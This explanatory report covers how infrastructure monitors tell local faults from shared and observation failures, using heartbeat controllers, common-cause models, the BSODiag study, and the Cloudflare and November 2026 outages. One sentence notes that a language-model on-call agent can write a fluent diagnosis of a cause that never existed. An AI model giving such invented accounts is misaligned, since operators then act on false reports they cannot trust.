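# How AI monitors tell a system-wide failure from a local fault

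## What a monitor sees, and the three things an alarm can mean

A cloud service may run on thousands of servers and a power station on hundreds of pumps and valves, too many for staff to check every few seconds, so large technical systems depend on automatic monitoring. A monitor reads signals about other components and judges whether they are healthy. A controller acts on that judgement, for example by restarting or replacing a component. One program often does both jobs, but the distinction matters because a wrong judgement usually does little harm until something acts on it. *Gray failures*, part of Amazon Web Services' guidance on resilient cloud systems, also separates a "failure detector", which examines measurements, from a "failure response mechanism", which tries to correct what the detector finds.

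An alarm can mean that one component has broken, that many have broken from a single cause, or that the components are fine and the fault is in the monitor's own sensors, network or software. Each case needs a different response. An automatic repair meant for one case can turn a small failure into a large one when applied to another, so engineers put much of their work on monitors into telling the three apart.

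### A controller and 100 servers

For example, a controller might manage 100 servers that together run a website. Every ten seconds, each server sends a short message, called a heartbeat, containing little more than its name and the time. The controller keeps a table of the latest heartbeat from each server. If forty seconds pass without a new one, the controller marks the server as failed, starts a fresh server with the same software, moves the work there and shuts the old one down.

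Kubernetes, widely used open-source software for running programs across clusters of machines, follows roughly this pattern. Each machine, or node, sends heartbeats by updating a status record about itself and by renewing a small separate object called a Lease. The cluster uses these heartbeats to tell whether a node is available and to act when it is not.

A missing heartbeat does not show what failed. For a heartbeat to reach the table, the server must have power and a working operating system, and the program that sends heartbeats must get processor time. The network must then carry the message, and the controller must receive and process it before the deadline. A failure at any of these steps leaves the same entry in the table: nothing from server 17 since 12:00:00.

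When that entry appears, server 17's disk may have died, a faulty software update may have reached server 17 first as it spreads through all 100 servers, or a cable between server 17 and the controller may have come loose while customers still reach the server by another route. The controller's table is identical in all three cases. If forty servers went silent together, the table would also be the same whether the cause was a bad update or a dead network switch. Forty separate disk failures would produce it too, but that is extremely unlikely, which is why the number of simultaneous alarms is the best clue a simple controller has.

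### Four definitions

A **local fault** is confined to one component and has its own cause, such as the dead disk. In a **shared failure**, several components fail from one cause, such as the bad update. In an **observation failure**, the components are healthy, but the sensor, network path, data pipeline or monitor reporting on them is faulty, as with the loose cable. The table shows the consequences of each for the 100 servers.

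| Explanation | What is broken | What the monitor sees | Action that helps | Action that harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local fault | One server | Missing heartbeats | Replace that server | Leaving it in place, or rolling back software on all 100 |
| Shared failure | Something the servers have in common, such as an update | Missing heartbeats | Remove the common cause | Replacing servers one after another with new ones that have the same defect |
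| Observation failure | The path or program that reports on the servers | Missing heartbeats | Leave the servers running and repair the path | Replacing servers, which shuts down healthy ones |

Replacing the server is the right action only in the first of the three rows. A controller that can only replace servers therefore treats every alarm as a local fault. This is usually reasonable, since single machines break often, but it is wrong in the rare cases when an alarm means something else. Engineers have therefore added rules that suspend automatic replacement when too many servers appear to fail.

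Whether a failure is a shared failure or an observation failure depends on whether the components still do their job. If a failed network switch cuts forty servers off from both the controller and the customers, the servers are useless until someone fixes the switch, and the failure is shared. If the switch carries only heartbeats, the website is unharmed, and it is an observation failure. The hardware fault and the controller's table are the same in both cases.

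Observation failures of this kind occur in practice. In *Lifeguard*, a talk he gave as director of research at the software company HashiCorp, Currey described one that customers of its Consul software kept running into. Consul has machines check on each other by sending messages. If machine B doesn't reply to machine A in time, A asks a few other machines to try B, and if they fail as well, A spreads the report that B is dead. During denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a site with traffic, the machines at the edge of a customer's network became overloaded. But healthy machines deep inside the network, which the attack never touched, kept flipping between "failed" and "healthy", even though their logs showed plenty of spare processor time and good connections. HashiCorp's engineers eventually traced the fault to the machines sending the checks. Replies could reach an overloaded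 machine and sit unprocessed until the deadline passed, and that machine would then report a healthy neighbour as dead. Overloaded web services and video-processing jobs produced the same effect without an attack.

The fourth term, **cascading failure**, describes one failure causing the next, often by shifting load to what remains. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in its handbook on running large services, describes it as a failure that grows through positive feedback. One copy of a service fails from overload, the remaining copies take on its share, and each becomes more likely to fail in turn. Whether this happens can depend on how many copies fail at first. If each of the 100 servers runs at 70% of its capacity and ten fail, the other ninety can carry the load at about 78%. If forty fail, the remaining sixty would need to run at 117%, which is more than they can handle.

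A cascade can start from any row of the table. A local fault can start one if the system has little spare capacity, and a controller that shuts down forty healthy servers because of a broken switch can start one by itself. Reliability engineers do not all classify cascades the same way. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for vehicle electronics, excludes cascades from common-cause failure, which must result "directly" from a single event or root cause, though it adds that a cascade can be among the root causes of a common-cause failure. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, a 2018 staff report from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), takes a broader view and lists an unintended cascade from another failure in the plant among the possible shared causes. The narrower usage is more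 helpful for a controller because common-cause failures and cascades need different remedies. Rolling back a faulty update fixes a common-cause failure that the update produced, but a cascade may continue after its original cause has gone, for as long as the surviving servers are overloaded.

### When the alarm stays silent

Heartbeats can also make a faulty server look healthy. A server with a failing disk may answer customers at a tenth of its normal speed, or return errors, and still send a heartbeat every ten seconds. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) drew on experience with production cloud systems to argue that subtle faults like these, rather than clean crashes, cause most major breakdowns in availability. They call the central feature of these faults differential observability, meaning that a problem affects applications but the system's own failure detectors do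 not register it.

AWS gives the example of a system serving three applications, which measure its average response time at 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds. To reduce noise, the system's detector tracks the overall average, 53, and triggers a response only when that average exceeds 60. If the third application's figure rises to 70 while the others hold steady, the overall average stays below 58. The averaging hides the fault, so the detector does not trigger a response even though one customer's response time has risen by a quarter.

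This complicates the table because a shared failure may produce forty alarms, two, or none. A monitor with one kind of signal can make both errors, and tightening its threshold to catch slow servers makes it more likely to flag healthy ones as faulty.

### Common cause and common mode

Reliability engineers have studied shared failures for half a century, mostly in nuclear power, and have two overlapping terms for them, whose meanings have changed. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used "common-mode failure" for every kind of dependent failure. Later risk assessments separated the kinds and came to use "common-cause failure" for redundant components that fail from a shared cause, such as a common design, manufacturer, maintenance crew or environment.

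Current definitions of "common mode" differ. ISO treats it as a special case of common cause, in which several elements fail in the same manner from one cause. The nuclear section of Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, also requires the same manner and a single cause in *common mode failure* (2014). The general reliability section's later entry, *common mode failures* (2024), requires only that the items share a failure mode, and their causes may differ. Forty servers that stopped responding for forty unrelated reasons would count as a common mode failure under the 2024 definition but not the other two.

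The 2024 definition has an advantage for monitoring because it describes what the signals contain. The controller's table records failure modes, such as silence, and the cause has to be inferred from them. But the cause determines which repair will work, so "shared failure" here always means failures with a common cause, whatever they look like.

The inference can go wrong even when an engineer inspects the broken parts. NRC's staff report gives the example of two motor-operated valves under the same badly controlled procedures. Valve A fails because someone set its limit switch incorrectly. An inspector who finds valve B's limit switch correctly set might conclude that A's fault was a one-off, but the same poor procedures could have left B with badly installed packing. The failures share a cause and a coupling factor, the report's term for the condition that exposes several components to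 one cause. The valves' coupling factor is their common maintenance process, and for the 100 servers it could be the update system that delivers one company's software bug to every machine.

According to the same report, poor maintenance may also make failures cluster in time without making them simultaneous. For example, an update that leaks memory would bring servers down over an afternoon as each one runs out. A controller that checked only for servers going silent at the same time would treat these as separate local faults.

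For a controller deciding what to do in the next minute, on-time heartbeats from ninety-nine servers are evidence that server 17's fault is local, though weaker evidence if the update has so far reached only one of those ninety-nine. NRC practice is more cautious, but its purpose is to score a plant's risk after an event. When one emergency diesel generator fails because of a deficiency at the plant, NRC analysts do not treat a successful test of the others as removing the raised risk of a common-cause failure. The guidance for the NRC's failure database also counts components that are degraded, or that would have failed if called upon, alongside those that actually failed.

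### What redundancy protects against

Engineers usually guard against broken components by adding spares. Suppose three servers hold copies of the same data, and each is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, the probability that all three are down at once is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If they also share a power circuit that fails 0.1% of the time, shutting down all three, that probability rises to about one in a thousand.

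In general, if $n$ copies each fail independently with probability $p$, and a shared cause disables all of them with probability $c$, the chance of losing everything is

$$P = c + (1-c)\,p^n.$$

Adding copies shrinks $p^n$ very quickly but doesn't change $c$. With a fourth copy in the example, the independent part falls to one in a hundred million, but the total is still about one in a thousand. Only a change to the shared cause, such as adding a second power circuit, would lower the total much further.

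Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) notes that the potential for such failures makes redundancy less effective. According to the NRC's staff report, operating experience and risk studies both show that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems in commercial nuclear plants. Redundant equipment in those plants covers most independent failures, so shared failures make up much of the remaining risk. The same is probably true of a well-run fleet of servers. Its controller handles local faults so smoothly that few people notice them, and the outages customers remember tend to come from something the servers had in common.

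Redundant observers have the same limit. ISO's vocabulary describes a system that compares two temperature sensors and moves to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both drift in the same direction, the difference stays under 5 °C and the comparison does not detect the drift. NRC's *Item C-13*, in its catalogue of generic safety issues, includes the related hazard of using the same sensors for the control system, which runs the plant, and the protection system, which is meant to catch the control system's errors. One bad reading can then cause errors in both. A second monitor for the 100 servers would add little if it read the same table of heartbeats.

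### Monitors that learn

A person chose the number in the forty-second rule, and anyone can read it, so the rule is not artificial intelligence in any useful sense. An AI monitor uses a trained model to make its judgements, and the term covers quite different kinds of monitor.

The simplest AI monitor is an anomaly detector. Engineers train a model on some weeks of the servers' telemetry (the measurements, logs and traces that a system sends to its monitors). The model learns which combinations of processor load, memory use and response time are normal, then flags departures from them. It might catch the slow server that still sends its heartbeats, but it might also flag all 100 servers on the first morning of a sale, when the traffic is new but nothing is wrong.

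A robotaxi's perception system is a less obvious case. It turns camera, radar and laser readings into a description of the road, including the state of the traffic lights, so it also assesses whether the city's equipment is working. If it reports a dark traffic light, the bulb or controller at that junction may have failed, the whole district may have lost power, or there may be mud on the camera. These possibilities match the three rows of the table, and the system has to tell them apart while the car is in traffic.

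The third kind is a language-model agent on call for a cloud service. When an alert arrives, the agent reads the logs, queries the dashboards and writes a diagnosis in place of an engineer. If its operators also let it restart servers or roll back updates, it is a controller as well. Unlike the forty-second rule, it can look for more evidence before settling on a cause, but it can also write a fluent account of a cause that never existed.

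Most of the well-documented practice in telling these situations apart comes from fixed-rule controllers in cloud computing and older safety-critical industries. It is much less certain how well that practice applies to trained models. A badly chosen threshold or a badly trained model can misjudge all 100 servers at once, and either would be an observation failure. An engineer can find the threshold in a configuration file and work out in advance which conditions will trigger it. A trained model usually has no such line to read, so its designers may not learn which condition triggers the alarms until they arrive.

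## Many alarms at once: inferring a shared cause

If one server out of 100 goes silent, the fault is almost certainly its own, but if forty do, they almost certainly share a cause. A controller that replaces servers automatically needs a rough threshold between one and forty, above which a shared cause is more likely than separate faults. We can calculate it with elementary probability if we know how often single servers fail and how often something hits many of them together.

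### The odds for 100 servers

Suppose each server has a probability of 0.001 of failing on its own in a given time window. If the window is a day, each server fails about once every three years. Suppose also that a shared event, such as a bad update or a dead switch, occurs in one window out of 10,000. Since nobody knows how far such an event would spread, we assume that it is equally likely to leave any number of servers silent, from 0 to 100. These figures are only illustrative, but changing them affects the answer less than one might expect.

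If the faults are separate, the binomial distribution gives the probability that exactly $k$ of the 100 servers fail:

$$P(k) = \binom{100}{k}\,(0.001)^k\,(0.999)^{100-k}.$$

The first factor counts the ways to choose $k$ servers from 100, the second is the probability that those servers all fail, and the third is the probability that the rest keep working. For four and five servers the terms are

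$$P(4) = 3{,}921{,}225 \times 10^{-12} \times 0.9084 \approx 3.56 \times 10^{-6},$$

$$P(5) = 75{,}287{,}520 \times 10^{-15} \times 0.9093 \approx 6.85 \times 10^{-8}.$$

The 0.0001 probability of a shared event is spread evenly over 101 possible counts, so the probability that a shared event occurs and produces any particular count is $0.0001/101 \approx 9.90 \times 10^{-7}$. Dividing this by the probability that local faults produce the same count gives the odds of a shared cause.

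| Silent servers | Probability from separate faults | Probability from a shared event | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.00000099 | 91,000 to 1 for a local fault |
| 2 | 0.0045 | 0.00000099 | 4,500 to 1 for local faults |
| 3 | 0.00015 | 0.00000099 | 150 to 1 for local faults |
| 4 | 0.0000036 | 0.00000099 | 3.6 to 1 for local faults |
| 5 | 0.000000068 | 0.00000099 | 14 to 1 for a shared event |
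| 6 | 0.0000000011 | 0.00000099 | 910 to 1 for a shared event |

The fifth silent server multiplies the odds of a shared event by 52. Because each extra server changes the odds so much, errors in the two starting numbers have a limited effect. If servers fail twice as often as assumed, the odds are 2 to 1 for local faults with five silent servers and 16 to 1 for a shared event with six, so the tipping point moves by one server. If shared events are ten times as common as assumed, the odds already favour a shared event with four silent servers, by about 2.8 to 1. A controller would still have to weigh the harm from each kind of mistake, which can justify a threshold well away from even odds.

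### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers also studied shared causes, but they wanted to predict how often redundant pumps or valves would fail together, so that they could include the figure in a plant's risk assessment. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, dates the first guideline on modelling these failures to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and lists later ones from 1989 to 2007.

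The simplest of the models they cover is the beta-factor model. It splits a component's failure probability $q$ into two parts. A fraction $\beta$ comes from causes that disable the whole group at once, and the remaining $1-\beta$ comes from causes that affect only that component. For a group of $m$ redundant components, the probability of losing all of them is approximately

$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta q + \big[(1-\beta)\,q\big]^m.$$

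In the earlier example, three servers hold copies of the same data and each is down 1% of the time. If 5% of each server's failures come from a common cause, the probability that a common cause has taken down all three is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The probability that all three are down from independent failures is 0.0095³, or about 0.00000086. All three are therefore down together about one time in 2,000, compared with one in a million if all their failures were independent. The model appeals to engineers largely because it needs only one extra number, the share of failures with a common cause, and records of rare joint failures usually contain too little data to estimate more.

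Beta can also be read as the probability that a common cause was responsible, given that a component has failed. The figures for the 100 servers imply a value close to the 5% just used. A shared event silences half the servers on average, so shared events add 0.00005 to each server's 0.001 probability of failing on its own, and they account for about 4.8% of any one server's failures. Before anyone checks the other 99 servers, there is about a one in 21 chance that a shared event silenced server 17. If all 99 are healthy, the chance falls to about one in 91,000.

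The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause takes out the whole group, so a monitor using it would have to treat five silent servers out of 100 as five separate faults. Engineers developed richer models to allow for partial failures. The alpha-factor model has a separate parameter for each number of components that can fail together, equal to the fraction of failure events in which exactly that many fail. Analysts can estimate these parameters directly from test records. In the binomial failure rate model, a shared shock gives every component the same chance of failing. If every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, then every number of failures from 0 to 100 is equally likely, which is the assumption behind the table of odds. This assumption uses no knowledge of how shared events spread, so an operator with records of past outages should be able to do better.

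### Where the premises fail

The table treats local faults as independent, but heavy load breaks that assumption. Suppose a sale brings so much traffic that each server's chance of failing alone rises from 0.001 to 0.01. One server runs out of memory while another's disk queue jams, so separate faults now cluster together. At this rate, when eight servers go silent, separate faults are still about 7 times as likely as a shared cause, and a shared cause becomes more likely only at nine. A controller using the quiet-day threshold of five would declare a shared event too early.

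One failure can also cause others in a cascade by shifting load onto them. Zio (2025) gives the 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America as an example in lecture slides on dependent failures, and contrasts it with the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, a common-cause failure. In a cascade, the alarms may arrive within seconds of each other even though the first fault was local.

Shared events also make some counts from 0 to 100 more likely than others, because servers fail in the groups engineers installed them in. If each rack holds ten servers, a power fault is likely to silence exactly ten. If a data centre has three zones, losing one takes out about a third of the fleet. Ten silent servers in one rack mean something quite different from ten scattered over ten racks, though the count is the same.

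The length of the counting window also matters. If the update that leaks memory brings down one server in each of ten successive windows, the table wrongly gives odds of 91,000 to 1 for a local fault each time. Pooling the ten windows into one raises a single server's probability of failure to about 0.01 and the probability of a shared event to about 0.001. Ten failures in the long window then favour a shared event by about 140 to 1. But a long window also lets unrelated faults pile up and delays the answer. A shorter window admits fewer unrelated faults, so fewer failures are needed to indicate a shared event. If the original figures are daily, and the controller counts only servers that fall silent within the same forty seconds, three are enough for odds of about 29,000 to 1 in favour of a shared event. A monitor that has to catch both sudden and slow failures needs to count over windows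 of more than one length.

Even with perfect numbers, a high count of alarms points to a shared cause but doesn't show whether that cause lies in the servers or in whatever reports on them, as with the switch that carries only heartbeats. To find out, a monitor needs a different kind of evidence, such as checks from another location or the customers' traffic.

### Grouping the silent servers

A controller can usually look up each server's rack, zone, software version, and most recent change. If the silent servers share one of these attributes and the healthy ones lack it, that attribute is a candidate cause.

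The location of the silent servers can reverse the conclusion drawn from their number. Suppose the 100 servers stand in ten racks of ten, and the four silent ones are all in the same rack. The count alone favoured local faults by 3.6 to 1. If the four failed separately, the chance that they would all be in one rack is 10 × 210 ÷ 3,921,225, or about one in 1,900. Suppose also that one in ten of the shared events that silence four servers stays within a single rack. Finding all four in one rack is then about 187 times as likely after a shared event as after separate faults, so the odds become about 52 to 1 in favour of a shared event.

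An attribute shared by the failed servers is stronger evidence of a common cause when fewer servers have it. If 90 of the 100 run the same software version, four unrelated failures will all fall among those 90 about 65% of the time, so finding them there is almost no evidence that the version is at fault. If an update has reached only ten servers and all four silent ones are among them, that would happen by chance only about once in 19,000 cases. Operators who release updates to a few servers first can therefore tell more easily whether an update caused the failures.

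A large system may attach hundreds of labels to each server, so failed servers can share one by chance. If 200 unrelated labels each divide 100 servers into ten groups of ten, four random failures would share at least one label about a tenth of the time. Labels also overlap, because staff tend to install a whole rack at once with the same hardware and software. If the silent servers share both a rack and a software version, the monitor can separate the two explanations by checking servers that share only one of them, such as machines in another rack that run the same version.

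Recent changes deserve special attention because many outages follow them. But a busy operator makes changes all the time, so a change made twenty minutes before the first alarm is weak evidence of the cause unless it reached the servers that failed and not the others.

### Separating the cause from its victims

Grouping works when the silent servers share an attribute, but often they instead depend on the same component. If 100 web servers all read from one database and the database slows down, every web server may raise an alarm, and so may the database. The monitor then has to decide which of the 101 alarms to act on.

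A dependency map records which components rely on which others, which narrows the possible causes. For example, a database fault can slow the web servers, but a fault in one web server rarely slows the database. The order of events also helps, since a cause should come before its effects. Both clues can mislead, because the map may be out of date and a sensitive alarm on an affected component can go off before the alarm on the faulty one.

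*BSODiag* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines 95 "batch servers outages", in which a cluster of related servers goes down at once. The outages come from a large testing platform inside Alibaba's infrastructure during 2022 and 2023, and each affected dozens to hundreds of servers. Network failures were the root cause in 78.4% of cases, and failures of the data centre itself, such as power or cooling, in 14.8%.

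The researchers traced the failures around one outage, from two hours before it to fifteen minutes after, and no single record showed everything that happened. Alerts, which fire whenever a measurement crosses a threshold, included 305 reports of high processor use and 206 of partial network loss, many of them false alarms. Incident tickets, which group serious failures, recorded four switch reboots and two power-supply failures but not the minor faults. Only the change log showed that someone had replaced the refrigerant in an air conditioner.

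BSODiag, their diagnosis system, combines the three records. It first compares each device's alerts near the outage with its alerts from two to four hours earlier and keeps only those whose pattern has suddenly changed. It also discards recorded changes that were made automatically and keeps those that people started. Next, it checks past data for how often one type of failure occurred on the same day and in the same data centre as another, and uses a hierarchy written by experts to decide which of the two could have caused the other. It checks a database of physical connections to see whether the affected devices are linked. It then builds a graph of possible causes and runs a random walk over it, giving extra weight to early events and to those closely connected to the outage. The event the walk visits most often is its first choice of root cause.

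Duan and colleagues set up the system using the 27 outages from 2022 and tested it on the 68 from 2023. The test data contained more than a million alerts, 665 incident tickets and 7,644 changes.

| Method | True cause ranked first | True cause in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10.4% | 39.6% |
| Highest-level failure | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| Earliest failure | 35.0% | 70.1% |
| Best earlier system (COT) | 44.9% | 77.3% |
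| BSODiag | 54.2% | 87.5% |

The earliest-failure rule does much better than chance but still picks the wrong cause about two times in three. Its first choice was right for 41.2% of network failures and 22.5% of data-centre failures. Duan and colleagues attribute such gaps to the simpler hierarchy of networks, whereas power and cooling faults spread to several kinds of equipment. Heat may add to the problem, since a failing air conditioner warms every device in the room and the most fragile one raises the first alarm.

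BSODiag took 24.5 seconds per outage, against an average of about 30 minutes for Alibaba's technicians, so even a shortlist of three would save time. It was weaker at reconstructing how a failure spread. Its predicted paths matched the true ones by only 46.3% on average, against 42.6% for simply following the experts' hierarchy. The percentages cannot be plain counts from a single pass over all 68 outages, because 87.5% of 68 is 59.5. The more important limit for a monitor is that every test case was already a confirmed batch outage. The experiment therefore measured how well BSODiag finds the cause of a shared failure, but did not test whether it could recognise one or tell it from an observation failure.

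One of Alibaba's cases also suggests that an outage may not have a single root cause. Engineers traced the outage to a power failure, but they also found that an ageing switch had become less tolerant of heat and kept rebooting. Restoring the power without replacing the switch would have solved only half of the problem.

Seedat (2026), in *OpsCortex*, proposes a simpler method for online services. The design builds a map of which services call which others by watching them run. When an alarm arrives, a program walks the map to find every service connected to the faulty one, and then picks the service that crossed its warning threshold first:

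$$\text{root} = \arg\min_{s \in R(f)} t(s),$$

where $R(f)$ is the set of services connected to the faulty service $f$, and $t(s)$ is the time at which service $s$ first crossed its threshold. Only then does a language model come in. Its job is to explain the chosen cause, to challenge it if the signals disagree, and to recommend a fix. An engineer can therefore check how the program reached its answer before reading any generated text.

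The design also accounts for load by learning what is normal for each service at each hour of each day of the week, so a Monday-morning peak need not look like a fault. If a nightly job repeatedly sets off harmless alarms, the system adds it to a list of known noise, and removes it after a sudden spike or a steady upward drift.

Seedat tested the prototype on a four-service shopping site with eight kinds of injected fault, including a cascade. The trial showed that the parts run together, but it used no production data and did not compare the prototype's accuracy with that of other methods. The claim that the design would find the right cause in a real outage therefore rests only on argument so far. Seedat also concedes that the first-to-cross rule can fail when services break at almost the same time or when their faults feed back into each other. The closest thing to a measurement of the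 rule is Alibaba's 35%, though that version looked at physical equipment and did not limit the candidates to connected services.

### The same alarm on every run

Repeated alarms over time can point to a shared cause, just as simultaneous alarms across many components can. If one system repeats a job on different material and the same alarm sounds every time, the cause is probably something all the runs share.

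Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested this on an early-stage chain of AI components that checks audit documents. The researchers knew of two faults in how the components fitted together, one of which made a component read every document as an invoice. They generated a set of documents for each of 120 fictional companies, copied 100 of the sets with one error planted in each copy, and ran the chain 220 times. Fixed rules and statistical checks on the chain's records produced 10,453 findings.

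The researchers sorted the checks by how much their output varied between runs, measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). A check on whether extracted data matched the source documents produced 45.7 findings per run with a coefficient of 0.02, because the invoice fault affected every run alike. Two checks that looked for unusual runs had a coefficient of 1.25 because they produced no findings on most runs and one or two on the others.

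The steadiest check fired once on every run, giving it a coefficient of zero. It compared the number of documents expected in each run with the number processed, and found half of them missing. Boston and colleagues classed this as a structural defect, but a footnote traces it to the test equipment. Hidden files left by macOS had raised the expected count from 10 to 20, and the chain had processed all ten real documents. In this report's terms, it was an observation failure. The perfect regularity was correct evidence of a cause common to all 220 runs, but it could not show whether that cause lay in the system or in the test equipment.

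Because of the mistake, this one check produced 220 of the 243 findings that the method sent to human reviewers as critical. Meanwhile, runs with a planted error looked the same as clean ones. A fault that affects everything can therefore hide local faults as well as imitate them. These results come from one deliberately immature system working on synthetic documents, and the paper does not claim that the figures would apply to other systems.

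### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, filtering attacks and speeding up delivery. On 18 November 2025 much of that network began returning errors. The engineers didn't need a statistical test to see that the failure was shared, but they still had to find out what the machines had in common, and their first guess was wrong.

Cloudflare (2025) published its own account the same day. At 11:05 UTC, staff changed the access permissions on a database. A query that listed the inputs for a machine-learning model, which scores how likely visitors are to be bots, then began to return duplicate entries. The resulting file exceeded a 200-input limit in the company's traffic-handling software, which crashed as the file reached machines around the world. According to the company's timeline, the first errors occurred at 11:28, and an automated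 test caught the problem at 11:31.

Several things made an attack look likely. The whole network kept recovering and then failing again, which was very unusual for an internal fault. This happened because a database cluster produced a new file every five minutes, and engineers had updated only part of the cluster, so each new file could be good or bad depending on where the query ran. Cloudflare's public status page also went down, although another company hosted it and it did not depend on Cloudflare. The network had also recently faced a series of very large attacks from a collection of hijacked devices called Aisuru.

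The status page's failure was a coincidence, but it was reasonable to suspect an attack. The page had no connection to Cloudflare's systems, so an internal fault could not have brought it down, whereas an attacker could have targeted both. Two unrelated failures within the same hour seem much less likely, but a large outage offers many opportunities for coincidence.

The first symptom was misleading too. Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products use, seemed to be slow and to be causing problems in those products. From 11:32 to 13:05 the team tried to repair it with measures such as redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. But the fault was in the traffic software that requests to Workers KV passed through. A rule that treats the earliest alarm as the cause would probably have led to the same mistake.

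Grouping by version would also have given confusing results. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of the traffic software to a new one. The bad file made the new version return errors, while the old one kept working but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers on that version who blocked suspected bots shut out real people. A monitor that counted only errors would have shown the old version as healthy.

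The team was confident of the cause by 13:37, more than two hours after the alarm, and restored most traffic at 14:30 with an earlier copy of the file. The best clue was probably the timing of the failures. They could change only when a new file went out, every five minutes, and an outside attacker would have had no reason to follow that schedule.

### The US outages of November 2026

A year later, a similar argument took place publicly and nationwide. Within about ten days in November 2026, several large American institutions suffered outages, and many people concluded that someone was attacking them. The organisations shared no network, supplier or software that could obviously account for all the failures.

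The affected organisations gave separate explanations. Jones's *This Is A Cyber Attack. All Day* (2026), an article for The Epoch Times, summarises Microsoft's post-incident report. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) covers the aviation authority, the bank Chase and Apple. Conservative Free Press' *Legacy Tech Blindsides NSA* (2026) relays the explanation for the National Security Agency (NSA), which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, gave on Fox Business.

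| Outage | Stated cause | Did anyone blame a security patch? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, from 12 November | A defect unnoticed since July, a shift in traffic and reduced capacity | Not in Microsoft's stated cause |
| Federal Aviation Administration, 13 November | Work to replace copper cable flooded an older system with data | No |
| Chase, days later | A "software bug" | A senator's office did; Chase named only the bug |
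| Apple, the following week | An internal update | Apple did not specify |
| NSA internal network, from 17 November | Systems did not restart properly after patching | Yes, Clayton did; the NSA spoke of scheduled maintenance |

Officials concluded that these systems were not hit by a coordinated attack. Clayton told Congress on 18 November that the failures were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". Williams (2026) reported the same day, in *FBI Finds No Cyberattacks Behind Widespread Tech Outages*, that the FBI had found no evidence of malicious activity behind them. Hackers broke into several government systems later in the month, but *Tháng 11 'bão táp' của hạ tầng số Mỹ* (Báo Mới, 2026), a Vietnamese chronology, found no official evidence connecting the incidents.

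Many officials and executives offered a different kind of shared cause. AI models had become very good at finding security flaws in old software, and staff were rushing to fix the flaws before attackers could use them. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched patches to the NSA and banking outages. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) also covered reports that the banks and the agency had given this explanation. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws that one AI model had exposed.

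The mechanism is plausible and has a precedent. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the bad file, Cloudflare caused another outage, lasting about 25 minutes, while changing its configuration to protect customers from a newly found flaw in widely used web software. The rush to patch is a coupling factor even between organisations that share no component. In the 100-server example, it raises each one's chance of failing alone. The outages then cluster even though, as the officials said, each has its own immediate cause.

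People dispute how many of the outages the proposed shared cause explains. The evidence is strongest for the NSA outage. For the banks, it rests mostly on reports from politicians and unnamed participants. The aviation failure followed a hardware upgrade, and a week later Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, noted that nobody could yet say whether the new router was defective, someone had tampered with it or an installer had made a mistake. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of pressure to release fixes almost instantly, but attributed Microsoft's outage to a "latent bug" and a "perfect storm" of events. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything.

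Others still suspect an attack. Stuart Madnick, a professor of information technology at MIT who said he had no inside information, told Jones that the run of failures was highly unlikely to be chance. His argument has the same form as the odds for the 100 servers, and it too lacks the number of outages of this size that occur in an ordinary fortnight. The count for November is also uncertain, because once flights had stopped across the country, newspapers probably reported faults they would have ignored in October. Even if there were too many outages to be chance, that would be equally good evidence for hurried patching and for an attack.

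An independent investigation could compare the organisations' change logs and show which failures followed a security patch. The federal Cyber Safety Review Board used to carry out such reviews, but *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that it had been without members since January 2025. The aviation authority was investigating its failure together with L3Harris, the contractor that had been installing the router, and Microsoft had written its own report.

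## When the monitor itself has lost contact

When forty servers go silent, counting them and comparing their racks can show that they share a cause. That cause may be the controller's own network connection, or a controller so overloaded that it reads its messages late. The controller may also be at fault when only one server goes silent, and waiting longer does not rule this out.

### Crashed, slow or cut off

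Suppose the controller's rule for declaring a server dead eventually catches every real crash. Server 17 crashes at 12:00, and the controller declares it dead at 12:05. If server 17 had only frozen at 12:00 and resumed sending heartbeats at 12:06, the controller would have received the same messages up to 12:05 and wrongly declared it dead. With a rule that waits longer, a longer freeze causes the same mistake. The controller would also receive the same messages if a technician unplugged the server's network cable at 12:00 and reconnected it at 12:06.

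The argument works only if there is no limit to how long a server can freeze or a message can take. If delays were guaranteed never to exceed a minute, a controller that waited longer than that would never mistake a slow server for a dead one. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), studied systems with no such guarantee. Earlier work had proved that in these systems no deterministic procedure can ensure that a group of machines agrees on a decision if even one of them may crash. Chandra and Toueg trace this result to the difficulty of telling a crashed machine from a "very slow" one.

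"Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems" examines which detector mistakes a system can tolerate. In its model, each machine keeps a list of the others it currently suspects of having crashed, and can add or remove names at any time. Completeness describes how well the lists capture real crashes, and accuracy describes how well they avoid false suspicions. A detector has strong completeness if every crashed machine eventually appears permanently on the list of every working machine, and weak completeness if it eventually appears permanently on at least one working machine's list. Strong accuracy means that no machine is listed before it crashes, and weak accuracy means that at least one working machine is never listed.

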